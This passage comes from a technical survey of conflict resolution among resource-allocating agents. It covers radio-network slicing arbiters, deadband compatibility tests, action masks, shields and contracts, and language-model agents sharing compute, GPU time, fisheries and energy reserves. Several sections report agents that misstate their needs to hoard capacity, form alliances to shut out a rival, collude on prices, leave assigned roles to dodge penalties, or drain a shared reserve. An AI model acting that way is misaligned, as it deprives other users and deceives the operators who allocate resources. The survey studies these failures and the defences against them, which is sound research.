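| Time slice 2 missed its data-rate target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

AURA clearly steadied the settings and protected slice 2. However, slice 2 did worse with the SLA agent alone than with both agents, so the interaction between them did not cause its poor service. The simulated radio link was so noisy that slice 1 usually missed its delay target whatever its quota, which probably led the SLA agent to keep requesting more blocks.

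The cap's movement is better evidence of interaction, but the experiment lacks a run with only the efficiency agent. At the data rate measured per block, the starting traffic needed about 23 blocks, or 48% of the initial cap. The efficiency agent would therefore have started cutting the cap even without a rival. From the second surge on, the cap did not move in two of the five runs, and it moved by more than the predicted minimum of four blocks in only one.

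Both agents follow fixed rules, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang chose so that they could attribute any instability to the agents' interaction rather than to a learned policy. The study therefore examines how two reasonable rules interfere with each other and provides no evidence about the objectives agents learn in training.

AURA also did not help slice 1. It rejected 548 proposals, 537 of them because the quotas would have added up to more than the cap. The settings settled near quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44. These quotas add up to exactly the cap, so AURA has to reject a larger quota or a smaller cap.

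Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mainly blame the efficiency agent for these rejections. But that agent acts every five seconds and can make only about 360 proposals in five runs, so at least about 180 of the rejected proposals must have come from the SLA agent. They suggest letting an agent propose linked changes, such as raising the quota to 28 and the cap to 46 together.

The traffic in this test gave the agents little useful to do. Fixed settings served slice 2 about as well as AURA did, and slice 1 somewhat better.

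### When both objectives can be met

An arbiter is unnecessary if the applications can all get what they want. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, model each agent as having a target r and a tolerance δ for some measured quantity. The agent acts only when the measurement leaves the range from r − δ to r + δ, which engineers call a deadband. Two agents that monitor the same quantity are compatible if their ranges overlap:

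|r_1 − r_2| ≤ δ_1 + δ_2

With more than two agents, testing every pair on every quantity they share is enough, because if every two ranges on a line overlap, all of them have at least one point in common.

To measure how far an agent is from being satisfied, Zolghadr and colleagues use SLA drift. If y is the measurement and the range runs from l to h, the drift at that moment is

max(0, (l − y)/l, (y − h)/h)

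This is zero inside the range and the relative distance to the nearer end otherwise. They average it over time and then over the two agents.

In their simulations, one agent requests more resource blocks when throughput is too low, and the other saves energy by requesting fewer when throughput is higher than it needs to be. Each has a tolerance of 10 megabits per second. Two of the settings they tested work out as follows:

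| Megabits per second | Compatible targets | Incompatible targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughput agent | 33, so 23 to 43 | 40.5, so 30.5 to 50.5 |
| Energy agent | 23, so 13 to 33 | 15.5, so 5.5 to 25.5 |
| Distance between targets (limit 20) | 10 | 25 |
| Shared range | 23 to 33 | None |
| Throughput agent's drift at 28 | 0 | 2.5/30.5 = 8.2% |
| Energy agent's drift at 28 | 0 | 2.5/25.5 = 9.8% |

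Zolghadr and colleagues let compatible agents share control. They apply a priority rule only to incompatible agents, keeping the higher-ranked agent's decision and suppressing conflicting requests from the other. Sharing control kept the average drift below 0.2% while the targets were at most 17 apart, whereas the priority rule needlessly left one of the same agents unsatisfied. In a second test, with 50 users and compatible targets, drift was about 0.2% with shared control and 4% with the priority rule.

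When the targets were 25 apart, the energy agent took priority, and the average drift was about 26%. If the energy agent was satisfied, the throughput agent's drift must have been about 52%, or a throughput of about 14.6 megabits per second. The cell could deliver 28 megabits per second, which would have reduced the average drift to 9.0%. The priority rule cannot produce this compromise, although an operator who puts energy first might not want it.

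Compatible targets can also be impossible to meet. When the targets were 18 to 20 apart, the shared range was so narrow that none of the six permitted allocations produced a throughput inside it, and drift rose to about 5.8%. In the second test, the shared range started at 37 megabits per second, but 30 users requested only 30 megabits per second in total, so no policy could satisfy both agents.

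The test covers only direct conflicts. It would not flag the SLA agent and the efficiency agent, because one sets quotas and the other sets the cap.

### Ranking targets instead of applications

Some methods fall between suppressing an application and leaving it alone. One of them, QACM, chooses parameter values that satisfy as many applications as possible, according to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026).

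The xApps in *xTRUCE* submit performance targets, and the arbiter chooses the settings. It treats physical limits and the operator's own rules as fixed. Within those constraints, it minimizes the sum of squared shortfalls for the most important class of targets, then does the same for each less important class in turn without worsening the result for any class above it. Squaring spreads a shortage across the targets in a class, because one shortfall of 4 counts as 16 while two shortfalls of 2 add up to 8.

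Xia and colleagues simulated a network in which three protected users had a guaranteed rate of 2 megabits per second. They selected network conditions in which the guarantee was achievable, and deliberately corrupted the xApps' proposals. Their arbiter always met the guarantee. A simpler method, which scaled the requests back until they were physically possible, left at least one protected user below that rate in 65% to 92% of steps.

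The ranking itself mattered less. In an overloaded network, treating all targets as equally important left the top-ranked users at most about 0.1 megabits per second short of their target of 3.

The arbiter also tells each xApp how far it missed its targets and which limits were responsible, using the limits' Lagrange multipliers. An xApp driven by the language model ChatGPT-5.6 started with an impossible target and corrected it after one round of this feedback. Over 16 rounds, its target went unmet 24% of the time, compared with 79% when the xApp learned only whether it had succeeded. The rate fell because the xApp made more realistic requests rather than because the network became faster.

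### Agents that learn to negotiate

Slice agents can also learn to avoid conflicts without an arbiter. Perepu, Martins and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for intent-based service assurance in cellular networks*, trained agents for three services on a common reward, with weights that set which service to favour in a shortage. After training, the agents acted without exchanging messages.

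*Towards Cloud-Native Agentic Protocol Learning for Conflict-Free 6G* (Camargo, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that do communicate. Three slices share a server with a capacity of 40 billion processor cycles per second, split by default into 15, 15 and 10 billion. In each interval, an agent chooses how much capacity to take and sends one of three signals, 1, 2 or 3. The signals have no meaning at first, and the agents learn to use them during training.

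If the agents take 18, 14 and 10, the total of 42 exceeds the capacity. The first agent is the only one above its default share, so it receives a penalty and goes back to 15. When there is no conflict, lower latency gives an agent a higher reward.

After 500 training episodes on synthetic traffic, conflicts occurred less than 3% of the time, and the slices used about 85% of the server, compared with 57% under fixed shares. Agents trained without signals had considerably more conflicts. The latency results are less convincing. About 90% of one agent's measurements were below 200 milliseconds, but 200 milliseconds is far too slow for machine control.

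Agents that learn a private code have to train together, so an application from another maker could not interpret their messages. AURA can work with applications from different makers because it needs only a common format for proposals, and it checks every change before applying it. But AURA cannot suggest a better division of resources, whereas trained agents can learn that one slice is usually quiet when another is busy. Language models may avoid the need for a private code. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two slice agents exchange proposals and counter-proposals for bandwidth and processor time.

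### When an agent misstates its needs

AURA checks whether a change fits under the cap, but not whether the slice needs it. Suppose two slices have agents from different makers, with quotas of 22 and 18 blocks and a combined cap of 48. Slice 1 is meeting its target, but its agent asks for two more blocks four times, waiting long enough between requests for AURA to accept each one. The quotas are now 30 and 18. When slice 2 then needs more blocks, AURA rejects its agent's request because the quotas already fill the cap. In the log, this rejection would look like the result of a lack of capacity.

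The agent can also claim the highest priority class, because it sets the class in its own proposal. Xia and colleagues prevent this by having the operator assign priorities. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing declared effects with observed outcomes and isolating agents whose behaviour does not match. That would catch an agent that announces two blocks and takes four, but not one that announces and takes two blocks it does not need.

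A false target can also make compatible agents fail the compatibility test. In the compatible example, the energy agent's target was 23. If it reports 12, its range appears to be 2 to 22, which no longer overlaps the throughput agent's range of 23 to 43. The priority rule then applies, and if the energy agent ranks higher, it controls the allocation alone. Its measured drift can be zero because the operator computes drift from the reported range.

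Charging for requests is one possible defence. *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing Using Multi-Agent Systems* (Prediger, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) gives each slice agent a budget for auctions held every 30 seconds. The highest bidder wins extra capacity and pays the second-highest bid, while the other slices keep a guaranteed minimum. Frequent winners use up their budgets, but the price does not depend on how much capacity the winner requests, so a winner can exaggerate the amount at no extra cost. The agents in the experiments bid by a fixed formula, so none of them tried this.

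*Network Slicing Games* (2016) instead gives each tenant a fixed share of the whole network to divide among its customers. A tenant that claims more at one base station has less left for the others, but it may still shift its claims strategically towards congested stations.

Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study allocation without payments, for cases such as medical supplies where the planner has to rely on what recipients report. A simple rule gives each recipient what it asks for, up to a cap set in advance. A recipient gains nothing by asking for more than the cap, and if it asks for more than it needs below the cap, it has to store or discard the surplus. In their simulations, failing to account for false reports could lead to substantially worse results than using rules that make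 honesty the best choice.

When CoSlice scaled down all requests in proportion, a slice that exaggerated its needs could take ten blocks from its neighbour. With a cap of 50 blocks each, a slice would gain nothing by exaggerating. But if one slice needs 80 blocks and the other 20, the cap leaves 30 unused.

Salamat and colleagues assume that a surplus is a burden to its recipient. But a slice agent with a misaligned objective might value every additional block, whether or not its customers use it. It would then request the full cap every time, and the request would truthfully reflect its objective.

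## Action masks, commit checks and shields

The multiplier method finds the right price for a limit partly by letting agents exceed it, as when the three server tenants demanded 120 units from a supply of 60. If even one violation is unacceptable, designers can instead block the actions that would cause it. An action mask removes these actions from an agent's options before it chooses. (This is unrelated to masking in the sense of hiding a misaligned objective behind met constraints.) A commit check, such as an arbiter in a mobile network, tests a decision just before it takes effect.

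*Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for 5G Routing under Side Constraints* (Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) uses both to route traffic through a simulated 5G network, with traffic data from Montreal. Each of six services, including video, augmented reality and industrial control, has its own agent. The agents learn with PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO builds on.

Each request has a source, destination, bandwidth and maximum delay, and must pass through certain network functions in a fixed order. The agent builds the route one hop at a time. At each node, the mask leaves only the neighbours the agent can reach without exceeding a link's capacity or the request's remaining delay budget.

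### How a mask changes a choice

A policy network gives each possible hop a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three hops become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first hop uses a full link, an action mask removes it before the softmax step. The other two hops then get 73% and 27%, and the agent cannot choose the full link even while exploring.

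*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the update is still a valid policy gradient when invalid actions are masked. The usual alternative is to give the agent a negative reward for each invalid action. This scaled badly in the paper's experiments, and when there were many invalid actions, the agent sometimes struggled to find even its first reward.

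*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that training without a mask can also suppress valid actions. When an agent learns to avoid an invalid action in one state, features shared between states can make it less likely to take the same action in unvisited states where the action is valid. For example, a routing agent that learns to avoid a link at rush hour might also avoid it at night, when the link is empty.

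### Two agents and the last 120 megabits

Each of the six agents copies the current state of the network, plans a route on its copy, and then asks to add the route's bandwidth and processing load to the shared state. Because the agents do not wait for one another, a copy can be out of date by the time its agent has finished planning.

Suppose a link carries at most 1,000 megabits per second and 880 are in use. An industrial request needs 70 and an augmented-reality request needs 100:

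| Step | In use on the link | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents copy the network state | 880 | Each copy shows 120 free |
| Both plan a route over the link | 880 | Both masks permit it |
| The industrial agent commits 70 | 950 | Accepted |
| The augmented-reality agent tries to commit 100 | 950 (would be 1,050) | Aborted |

A lock makes the commits happen one at a time, so the second check includes the bandwidth the first commit added. Without the lock, the program could check both requests against 880, accept both and overload the link.

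An aborted request counts as rejected, even if another route had room. If the augmented-reality agent had finished planning first, its request would have gone through and the industrial one would have failed. The faster agent gets priority, even when the other agent's service needs the link more.

The commit step enforces capacity limits better than delay limits. Racedo and colleagues check the delay while the agent plans, using the processor load in the agent's copy. If another agent has since added work to the same server, the true delay may be longer than the calculated one.

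### Six agents against one

The baseline is a single PPO agent that routes all six services, also with a mask. The results are averages over five runs:

| | Single agent | Six agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests accepted | 97.81% | 98.48% |
| Training time | 7 h 25 min | 5 h 12 min |
| Time to route the test traffic | 45 min 22 s | 38 min 33 s |

Delays were similar for each service. These figures fit Racedo and colleagues' conclusion that the six agents match the baseline on service while training about 30% faster and routing the test traffic 15% faster. They also claim that separate agents cope better with faults and shifts in demand, but the evidence for both claims is weak because they report no test in which an agent fails, and the test traffic followed patterns similar to the training traffic. The two systems also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so working in parallel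 may not explain all of the time saved. Because both systems used masks, the comparison does not show how much the masks helped.

Like the pooled on-time rates of radio slices, the overall acceptance rate could hide poor service for a small group of customers. If it counts every request equally, the six agents rejected about 715 of the 47,061 test requests. Had all of those been for augmented reality, 45% of that service's 1,594 requests would have been rejected. The actual failures were more spread out, but augmented reality and sensor traffic had higher failure rates than the other services.

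Most failures were dead ends, in which the agent reached a node with no permitted next hop. Augmented reality traffic needs a lot of bandwidth, so the shortest route is often full, and the traffic's 20-millisecond limit rules out long detours. Sensor traffic has a limit of 10 milliseconds, of which processing uses nearly four on average.

These dead ends occur because the mask checks only the next hop. A permissible hop can still lead to a node from which every continuation breaks a limit. In routing, the damage is small because the system rejects the request and the network stays within capacity. Other systems cannot drop the task when no safe option remains.

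### Looking further ahead with a shield

A shield blocks any action after which a violation could become unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge.

Designers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The rule that a water tank must never hold less than 1 litre is

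G(level ≥ 1)

This is a safety rule, which means that any violation is visible after a finite time and nothing that happens later can undo it.

Suppose consumers draw up to 2 litres from the tank at each step. A pump adds 2 litres per step while it runs, but takes one step to start or stop. To build the shield, a program starts with every state in which the tank holds at least 1 litre. It then removes the states with the pump off and 1 or 2 litres left, because consumers could take the level below 1 litre at the next step whatever the controller did.

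It repeats the test on the remaining states, now treating the removed ones as forbidden too. Here the controller can always avoid them, so the calculation stops. The shield permits any action that is certain to keep the system within the remaining states:

| Pump now | Level | Permitted for the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 5 litres or more | On or off |
| Off | 3 or 4 litres | On |
| Running | 3 litres or more | On or off |
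| Running | 1 or 2 litres | On |

When the tank holds 4 litres and the pump is off, the shield requires the pump to start, even though the level is still well above the lower limit. If the pump stayed off for another step, the level could fall to 2 litres with no water on the way.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to use a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which works as a mask, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen. Both protect the system during and after training, however badly the agent has learned.

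### Why one shield for everyone becomes too large

With several agents, whether an action is safe depends on what the others do at the same moment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) begins with one central shield for all the agents. If two robots stand side by side and the right one tries to move into the left one, the shield makes the right one stay put and gives it a penalty of 1. The shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, but this rule doesn't determine which agent should give way when changing either one's action would be enough.

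A central shield has to cover every combination of the agents' states and actions. If each agent has 100 states and five actions, there are 500 combinations for one agent, 250,000 for two and 62.5 billion for four. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each part of the state space its own shield, which agents join and leave as they move. This helps little if many agents meet in the same place.

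In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) computed shields for a line of cars that must stay between 0 and 200 metres apart. They stopped computing a central shield for two controlled cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the cars took 3 seconds.

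Separate shields do not work without some agreement between the agents. For example, a car can avoid hitting the one in front, but it cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each car assumes that the car behind will keep its distance, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this. The guarantees follow a fixed order from the back of the line to the front, so no car's guarantee depends on itself, even indirectly.

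### Certifying a set of promises together

Some tasks have no such order, because two agents each need a promise from the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) handles these tasks by certifying all the promises at once as a contract, which is a set with one promise per agent. The contract restricts what each agent may do and, unlike the contracts in Harvest, transfers no reward.

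Their opening example has two agents with two actions each, and the only unsafe combination is for both to choose 1. It fits a link with room for one more request, where each agent can claim the space or wait. Suppose the team earns 10 if agent 1 claims it, 4 if agent 2 does, and nothing if both wait:

| Method | Agent 1 may | Agent 2 may | Best team reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central shield | Claim or wait, if agent 2 waits | Claim or wait, if agent 1 waits | 10 |
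| Separate masks, safe whatever the other does | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| Agent 2 promises always to wait | Claim or wait | Wait | 10 |
| Agent 1 promises always to wait | Wait | Claim or wait | 4 |

If each agent has a separate action mask and no agent makes promises, the link always stays within capacity, but the agents never use its free space. With a promise from agent 2, they can recover the best outcome without having to communicate when they act.

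To certify a contract, the program first checks that the promises together imply the shared rule. It then builds a monitor for each promise, a small state machine that enters a bad state once the agent has permanently broken the promise. Finally, it combines the monitors with a model of the environment and removes states much as in the tank example. It keeps a state if it can give every agent a non-empty list of actions such that every possible outcome of every combination of listed actions is also a state it keeps. If the starting state remains, the program certifies the contract and uses each agent's list as its mask.

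Agents can rely on one another's promises without circular reasoning because the argument is by induction over time. No agent has broken a promise at the start, and if all the promises have held so far, agents that take only permitted actions will keep them for one more step.

Each agent must also be able to compute its own mask from what it observes, which is restrictive when agents see only part of the state. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies this setting and finds that shields can improve safety without reducing task performance.

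### Choosing between certified contracts

Several contracts may be equally safe but lead to very different rewards, as in the last two rows of the table. Adalat and colleagues choose between them with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the program records their average return. It then picks the contract with the highest value of

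average return + β √(log(1 + N) / n)

n is the number of blocks trained under that contract, N is the total for all contracts, and β sets how much to explore. Older blocks count for less because the agents' policies have changed since then.

Suppose one contract has averaged 8.0 over nine blocks and a second has averaged 7.5 over one block. With β = 1, the first scores about 8.5 and the second about 9.0, so the agents try the second again. These trials are safe because every contract on the list is certified and the program switches only between episodes.

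Adalat and colleagues prove that if one of the certified contracts permits the best safe policy, the best policy available under the listed contracts is just as good. They do not prove that the bandit algorithm will settle on the right contract or that the agents will learn the policy.

### Six small tasks

The experiments cover six simulated tasks and 15 algorithm variants, with three training runs for each setting:

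| Task | Rule | Contracts tested | Certified | Separate shields possible without promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Platoon | Every gap between cars stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland | No train is ever deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to load food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
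| RWARE | Empty warehouse robots make way for one carrying a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | Until the team reaches the goal, the runner can always get back through the doors | 2 | 1 | No |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Without promises, a holder could walk away and trap the runner, so the runner's mask has to keep it out of the doorways. In the certified contract, both holders promise to stay until the team reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

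In the tasks where separate shields were possible without promises, contracts raised the reward close to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield. In Pressure Plate, the comparison is one-sided because the mask without promises never lets the runner through a door. The search also certified only one contract there, so the bandit algorithm had no other contracts to choose from.

Training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary shields, about half an hour to an hour per run, but these times exclude the search for contracts. The tasks had only two or three learning agents. Certification still works on the combined state of the environment and all the monitors, so it faces the same growth that made the central shield for the cars infeasible. Brorholt and colleagues avoid much of that growth by giving each shield only the variables its agent observes, but their method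 requires an ordering of the agents and promises written by hand.

### The written rule and the assumed model

A shield's guarantee depends on the model used to build it. Alshiekh and colleagues do not require a complete model, but it must include any behaviour of the real environment that could break the rule. In the tank example, the model assumes that consumers draw at most 2 litres per step. If they draw 3 litres when the tank holds only 3 and the pump is off, the tank runs dry even though every action was on the permitted list.

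Many service-level targets are also unsuited to a shield. Suppose the long-run average delay must not exceed 20 milliseconds. No finite run of slow packets breaks this target for good, because enough fast packets later can bring the average back down. An operator could shield a stricter rule, such as a limit on each packet's delay or on the total delay within each hour. The multiplier method handles the original target directly, but without a guarantee during training.

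A shield also doesn't change what an agent is trying to achieve. Brorholt and colleagues point out that each of their cars still minimizes its own cost, which may not give the lowest total cost. A mask that enforces capacity has the same limitation, and the routing system is an example of how this can hurt another service.

Suppose the short route between two nodes takes 8 milliseconds and has 70 megabits per second free, while a detour takes 14 milliseconds and has plenty of spare capacity. A video request needs 4 megabits per second and has a delay limit of 100 milliseconds, so it can use either route. An industrial request that arrives a moment later needs all 70 megabits per second and has a delay limit of 15 milliseconds. Processing adds about 3 milliseconds, so the industrial request can use the short route but not the detour.

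If the video agent takes the short route, 66 megabits per second remain and the industrial request fails. If it takes the detour, the system can serve both requests. The mask and the commit check would allow either choice. The reward in Racedo and colleagues' system favours the short route, because each agent earns more for using fewer hops and nothing for leaving capacity for other services.

The video agent in this example has learned what its reward encourages. An agent trained to crowd out a competitor's service could make the same choice, and in both cases the log would show an industrial request with no permitted hop. Racedo and colleagues plan to add priorities to both the rewards and the commit step so that critical services can take precedence.

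A shield could instead always reserve 70 megabits per second on the short route for industrial traffic. The operator would have to know in advance which service needs that route most, and the reserved capacity would go unused whenever no industrial request arrived.

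## Language-model agents competing for compute and common stocks

The agents that route 5G traffic get their objectives from a reward, whereas a language-model agent usually gets its objective from a prompt, a written instruction that describes its role, goal and available actions. A program sends the prompt to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

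In most experiments with several language-model agents, researchers don't train the agents together. The models' weights stay fixed during the experiment, so an agent can adapt only to what appears in its prompt, such as a record of earlier rounds. These experiments can test whether a group coordinates under particular rules and instructions. They provide little evidence about what the group would learn over thousands of rounds with a Lagrange multiplier, because no training algorithm updates the agents' policies as the multiplier rises.

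### Requests that exceed the capacity

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, examine 15 ways in which groups of language-model agents can fail. One is competitive resource overreach, in which agents compete for a fixed budget of computing power. Each agent i requests the amount x_i that maximizes its own utility U_i(x_i), which rises with the request. Overreach occurs when three conditions hold:

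- The requests add up to more than the capacity C.
- The group's performance falls below a failure threshold.
- Some other allocation would have stayed within C and completed the group's task.

The third condition distinguishes overreach from a real shortage. Suppose three agents share 100 units of computing power and each needs 30 to finish its task. Each requests 50 to finish sooner, for a total of 150. If the server scales the requests down in proportion, each agent gets about 33 units and still finishes. If the overload instead cuts the server's output to 60 units, each agent gets 20 and none finishes. Only the second case is overreach, although the agents made the same requests in both.

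Part of the overreach that Huang and colleagues attribute to uncoordinated, individually rational requests comes from the objective itself. If an agent's utility always rises with the amount it requests, a larger request is always better, and the total will exceed any capacity. The utility U_i also omits throttling, because it depends only on the agent's own request. An agent that valued the units it received, instead of those it requested, could have a reason to request less.

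### Three agents and 20 cheap hours

An experiment with a rented GPU, the type of processor that runs language models, raises the same question of how much the designers built in and how much arose between the agents. Agents A, B and C each have a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The GPU costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24.

Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough to pay for its first stage at the cheap rate, and earns $500 for completing it. The second stage costs $120 at the cheap rate or $600 at the expensive rate, and no agent can afford the expensive rate.

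The agents queue in the order A, B, C, and an agent that finishes a stage goes to the back. It can also use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. Huang and colleagues made guarantees free in one condition and charged $80 for each in the other.

The agents' goal was to complete both stages while spending as little as possible. In four of six trials, A finished its first stage and moved C ahead of B. In one trial, A logged this move as "Creating an ally". In another, A expected the same profit either way but chose C to disrupt its competitors. A never used a guarantee for B, which was already next in line. C moved A to the front in four trials and B in two.

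| Order of stages | Cheap hours used | Jobs completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary queue: A, B, C | 18 | None |
| Free guarantees: A, C, A, C | 20 | A's and C's |
| Guarantees at $80: A, C, A | 16 | A's |

The first row follows from the rules, because three first stages take 18 hours and the two cheap hours left are too few for any second stage. The other rows show the typical orders that Huang and colleagues report.

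The paper counts a run as a monopolization failure if some agents use up all the cheap hours and another cannot afford to finish. The fee reduced the number of these failures. But the cheap period has room for only two complete jobs, so under any schedule at least one agent cannot complete its job in that period. The alliance between A and C completed as many jobs as possible, although B lost the $500 it would have earned in the ordinary queue.

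The fee did not help B either. After A finished, four cheap hours remained, too few for B's first stage, and B could not pay the expensive rate. The group completed one fewer job. An operator who wanted B to have a turn would need a rule reserving time for B.

The agents chose their own allies, but the designers had created the shortage and a rule whose only use was to promote another agent. It is also hard to tell from six trials how often such alliances would form.

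### How much depends on the prompt

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the instructions but kept the rules fixed. Three sellers of identical goods set prices over ten rounds and could message one another. When the prompt told them only to maximize their total profit, prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs. This happened in none of five runs when the prompt added general advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also described the sellers as patient and reward-seeking. None of the prompts mentioned collusion, but describing the sellers' personalities this way may have made it more common.

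Agents' behavior also depends on the model. In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points whenever it stood idle and could avoid the penalty by doing the picking agent's work. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini never did. A result from one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about language-model agents in general.

Changing the prompt is the easiest of the proposed remedies, but Huang and colleagues report that warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often insufficient when the environment did not enforce them. They recommend building restrictions into the system, such as audits, enforced fairness rules, and reporting schemes that make honesty worthwhile. For compute requests, this could mean capping what each agent can receive, as in the allocation rules for medical supplies described earlier.

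### Fishing from a shared lake

Harvest, the apple game, tests whether trained agents leave enough of a resource for it to regrow. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the corresponding test for language models. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, all the agents fish simultaneously, then the remaining stock doubles, up to 100. The stock collapses if it falls below 5, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

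Five agents that each take 10 units leave 50, and the stock then doubles to its original 100. They can repeat this every round and catch 600 units in total. If each tries to take 15, the stock falls to 25 and recovers only to 50. The agents empty the lake in the next round, having caught 125 units in total.

In the original experiments, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models survived more often. These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

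GovSim normally lets agents discuss their plans between harvests, and an agent can also receive a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as that agent was about to take. *Theory of Scene* removes both the discussion and the hint. The hint supplies part of the reasoning that most of the early models failed at, so survival rates with and without it measure different things.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds sanctions. Five agents share a fishery and write their own rules, under which they can penalize excessive catches, move resources between members or remove a member from the group. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five through harvesting alone.

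In that second case, agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted those laws down. Whether this was a failure depends on the group's purpose. If the agents stand for people, an operator might prefer a rule against sacrificing anyone. If they are interchangeable computing jobs, stopping one so that four can finish may be the obvious choice. Measuring success by whether every member survives is unsuitable for such jobs, because it counts any removal as a loss.

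### An energy reserve that agents drain

Agents in the fishery can coordinate through their laws, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that cannot communicate. Four households with solar power share an energy reserve. Each household can store energy in its own battery, contribute to the reserve, cut its demand or request energy at night. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maintain its own electricity service but none to preserve the reserve. The agents cannot see what the others have contributed or withdrawn.

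The reserve regrows by a logistic rule. With S units in a reserve of capacity K, the regrowth per round is

r S (1 − S/K)

where r sets the speed. As in the apple patch, regrowth is highest at half capacity. If K is 100 and r is 0.4, a reserve of 50 regrows by 10 units per round and a reserve of 20 by only 6.4. Withdrawals of 12 per round would reduce the first reserve by 2 units and the second by 5.6, so the decline speeds up.

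Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied r to change the ratio of the households' combined demand to the highest possible regrowth. They ran separate groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents. All three kept the average reserve at or above its most productive level when the ratio was 1 or less. At 1.1 and 1.2, all three drained it below that level. At 1.2, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and the same households later had less electricity.

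A better outcome was possible. Households preserved the reserve in a calculation that maximized the whole group's service, and also in one where each household maximized only its own service but valued service one round later at 95% of service now. The agents behaved like selfish households that care less about the future than that, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe them as acting like impatient optimizers.

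The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which each agent requested what it needed each night without weighing the future. Such agents would preserve the reserve up to a ratio of 1 and drain it above that. At a ratio of 1.2, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the highest possible regrowth, or almost exactly the households' combined demand. However, this figure varied widely across the three model families, from 1.04 to 1.48.

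Either way, a test with plentiful energy would have shown no problem. The agents had the same instruction in every condition, but it caused harm only when they requested more energy than the reserve could supply.

Like the GovSim teams in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these groups consisted of copies of one model. Using one model makes the results easier to interpret, because differences in ability cannot explain who exploits whom, but a commercial server hosts agents from many makers.

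### Slowdown relative to running alone

Agents that never negotiate still compete when their model calls run on the same GPUs. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, study this competition from the provider's side. One agent may make a few calls over several seconds and another hundreds over several hours, so a single deadline would mostly measure the difficulty of their tasks. They measure slowdown instead:

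S = (time running on shared hardware + time waiting) / time needed alone

An agent that would need 10 minutes alone but takes 30 has a slowdown of 3. Time spent on tools, such as running a test on another computer, does not count. Qiu and colleagues based their serverless latency targets on a similar comparison.

Slowdown rises when the server is busy, even if the server treats all agents equally. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalized slowdown, U, which compares an agent's progress with what it would have made with an equal share of the hardware. U = 1 means the agent made as much progress as it would have with an equal share, and U = 2 means it made half as much.

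When tasks share hardware, the provider cannot observe how long each would have taken alone. Lee and colleagues measure the model's speed at various text lengths on an otherwise idle machine, use those measurements to estimate the time for each step an agent completes, and add up the estimates. The method does not have to predict how much work remains. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the estimates were off by 0.1% to 0.3% on average.

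### Why a fair share can miss the target

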